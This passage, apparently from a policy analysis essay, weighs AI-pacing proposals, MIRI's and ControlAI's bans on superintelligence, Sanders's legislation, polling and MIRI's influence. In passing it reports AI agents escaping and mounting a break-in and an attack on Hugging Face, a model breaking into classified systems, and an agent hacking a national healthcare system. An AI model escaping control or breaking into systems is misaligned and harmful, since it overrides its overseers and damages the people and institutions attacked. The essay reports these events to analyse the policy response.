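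Unlike the six-week delay, the 14-day wait has an effect that depends on how fast AI is improving. If each generation of AI takes ten weeks to produce the next, two extra weeks lengthen the cycle by a fifth, but if it takes one week, they triple it. A legal version of this rule would therefore slow a fast takeoff more than a gradual one, if every company obeyed it and none found a way to improve AI without releasing a "new" model to its researchers.

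One company cannot provide that while others keep releasing models. Google released another frontier model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. On 1 December, the day after Amodei's announcement, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos presented Ergo, a large model that anybody can download and modify. Nobody can reliably recall such a model once it has been downloaded. Altman and Brockman wrote that shared standards were essential so that more cautious companies wouldn't lose out to their competitors. MIRI has long given this reason for wanting governments to act together.

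The harshest critic of pacing was Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. He argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. That seems too strong, since a delay reduces the risk if researchers or governments make any good use of it. His better point is that if developers are heading toward an AI nobody can control, going slower still gets them there.

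Yudkowsky had objected to the six-month pause in much the same way in 2023. MIRI's draft treaty also conflicts with Altman and Brockman's plan, which would let a company proceed once it had shown that its safeguards were good enough for the next level. MIRI doubts that anybody can show this before AI reaches the dangerous level, or even say where that level is.

ControlAI and MIRI want somewhat different restrictions. Miotti wants AI development short of superintelligence to continue, for defence and economic competition, and says his plan does not need a global regulator. MIRI would cap the training of general AI whatever its purpose and have an international body inspect facilities. A ban on superintelligence alone is much easier to defend in a legislature, but someone has to decide which projects are heading towards superintelligence. If MIRI is right that abilities can appear without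 warning, a company could break such a ban before realising it.

### Was Soares right about warning shots?

In 2022, after watching the response to Covid, Soares predicted that an AI accident would do little to make governments act sensibly. So far his prediction has held up fairly well. Almost five months after the break-in, neither the British nor the American government had backed a halt, and Congress had passed no law that would have prevented the break-in. In September, more than 100 Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess so that members could work on AI safeguards, but he sent members home to campaign.

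The break-in changed what politicians proposed. Sanders's bill of March 2026, U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), targeted new data centres, and in September he turned to superintelligence. Leading senators from both parties were also working on a bill to let the government block unsafe models and to make developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. Within weeks of the break-in, a Republican and a Democrat in the House had proposed independent evaluations and compulsory reports of serious incidents. Common Dreams wrote that Congress was unlikely to consider any of these before January 2027. Soares's critics, who thought he had given up on the Covid campaign too soon, could fairly say that it is too early to judge.

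Many of the politicians who reacted most strongly had made up their minds beforehand. Sobel had called for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal in a December 2025 article for the Labour website LabourList. The House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026, six months before the agents escaped. The break-in gave these politicians a better example and a larger audience.

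The American government had shown earlier in the year that it could act quickly against a danger it recognised. Writing in Persuasion in June, Miotti described its response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. The head of the National Security Agency said Mythos had got into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. When Anthropic then released a reduced version to the public, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from using it, and Anthropic had to disable both models. This drastic step restricted who could use the models but left companies free to train stronger ones. Yudkowsky had warned Tallinn about this kind of forceful but misdirected response.

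The companies reacted most strongly to the July break-in. Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down, and his rivals agreed within days. Soares's argument was about governments, so the companies' reaction doesn't refute it. But a prediction market had put the chance of an event alarming mainstream AI researchers at 7 per cent, which now looks much too low.

A worse incident might still produce a different result. In his Senate speech of 2 December, Sanders said Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's healthcare system. He also cited a statement by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. If incidents continue at this rate, governments will have many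 chances to respond differently from how Soares expects.

### What voters have said

The American public is worried about AI and wants Congress to do more. In *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella (2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a Gallup poll, 70 per cent opposed AI data centres in their area, and nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed. Sanders told the Senate that 81 per cent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. In the November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres.

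None of these questions asked about halting AI or banning superintelligence, and the results are hard to read as support for either. A respondent who sees a "moderate" risk might mean 1 per cent or 30 per cent, and those who want Congress to do more might want anything from labels on AI-generated images to enforcement by airstrike, as Yudkowsky proposed. A vote against a data centre may be about noise, electricity bills or water, and the company can usually build it in another county. Such votes do show that politicians can oppose the AI industry and win, which probably matters more to Sanders's colleagues than any estimate of extinction risk.

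Answers to even a direct question about a ban would depend on its wording. If a pollster defines superintelligence as AI able to overthrow governments, it is hard to see why anyone would want it. If the question mentions cures for cancer, or China building it first, some of the same people will probably change their answer. Asking whether companies should wait until superintelligence is "proven safe" also groups people who expect to wait two years with people who would wait forever.

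In July Sobel counted more than 125 British parliamentarians who recognised superintelligence as a threat and wanted binding regulation of the most powerful AI. In September, three days after Coxon's warning, just over 70 publicly asked the prime minister to adopt the bill to ban superintelligence. Even the larger group is under a tenth of the two Houses' more than 1,400 members. Miotti admitted in June that most policymakers weren't taking the danger seriously.

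### MIRI's share of the credit

ControlAI says in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and meant it as a first step towards an international agreement. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened the January debate on a moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

MIRI's influence is much harder to find. The Senate forum shows that congressional leaders were willing to hear from it in 2023. But neither the announcement of Sanders's bill nor its official summary mentions MIRI or its draft treaty. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) lists the people whose warnings Sanders planned to cite in December: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Amodei, Musk, Alexandr Wang of Meta, Christiano and more than 1,000 scientists. None of those named works at MIRI. In Britain, one peer who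 asked for a ban and an international agreement traced his interest to *The Silicon Idol*, a book by an Oxford astrophysicist that he had read decades earlier. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had also warned of AI that might evade human control, and members of the Lords are more likely to have heard this warning from him than from Yudkowsky.

MIRI may still have had an effect through other people. Sanders quoted Christiano, who had spent years arguing with Yudkowsky. Miotti's case for a ban closely resembles MIRI's: engineers grow AI without understanding it, a few companies control the supply of chips, and strong countries should stop anyone who refuses to join. But the resemblance is only weak evidence that he borrowed from MIRI, because anyone can find out who makes advanced chips, and many researchers have said that nobody understands how neural networks reach their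 answers. MIRI's more extreme demands may also have made a ban on superintelligence look moderate by comparison.

Without MIRI, legislators would still have seen ChatGPT, the agents' attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of people who build AI. Hinton and Bengio have stronger scientific reputations than anyone at MIRI, and Amodei is harder to dismiss as an enemy of the industry. Sanders told the Senate that he was no expert and was listening to the experts, and he mostly quoted people who had created the technology or were selling it.
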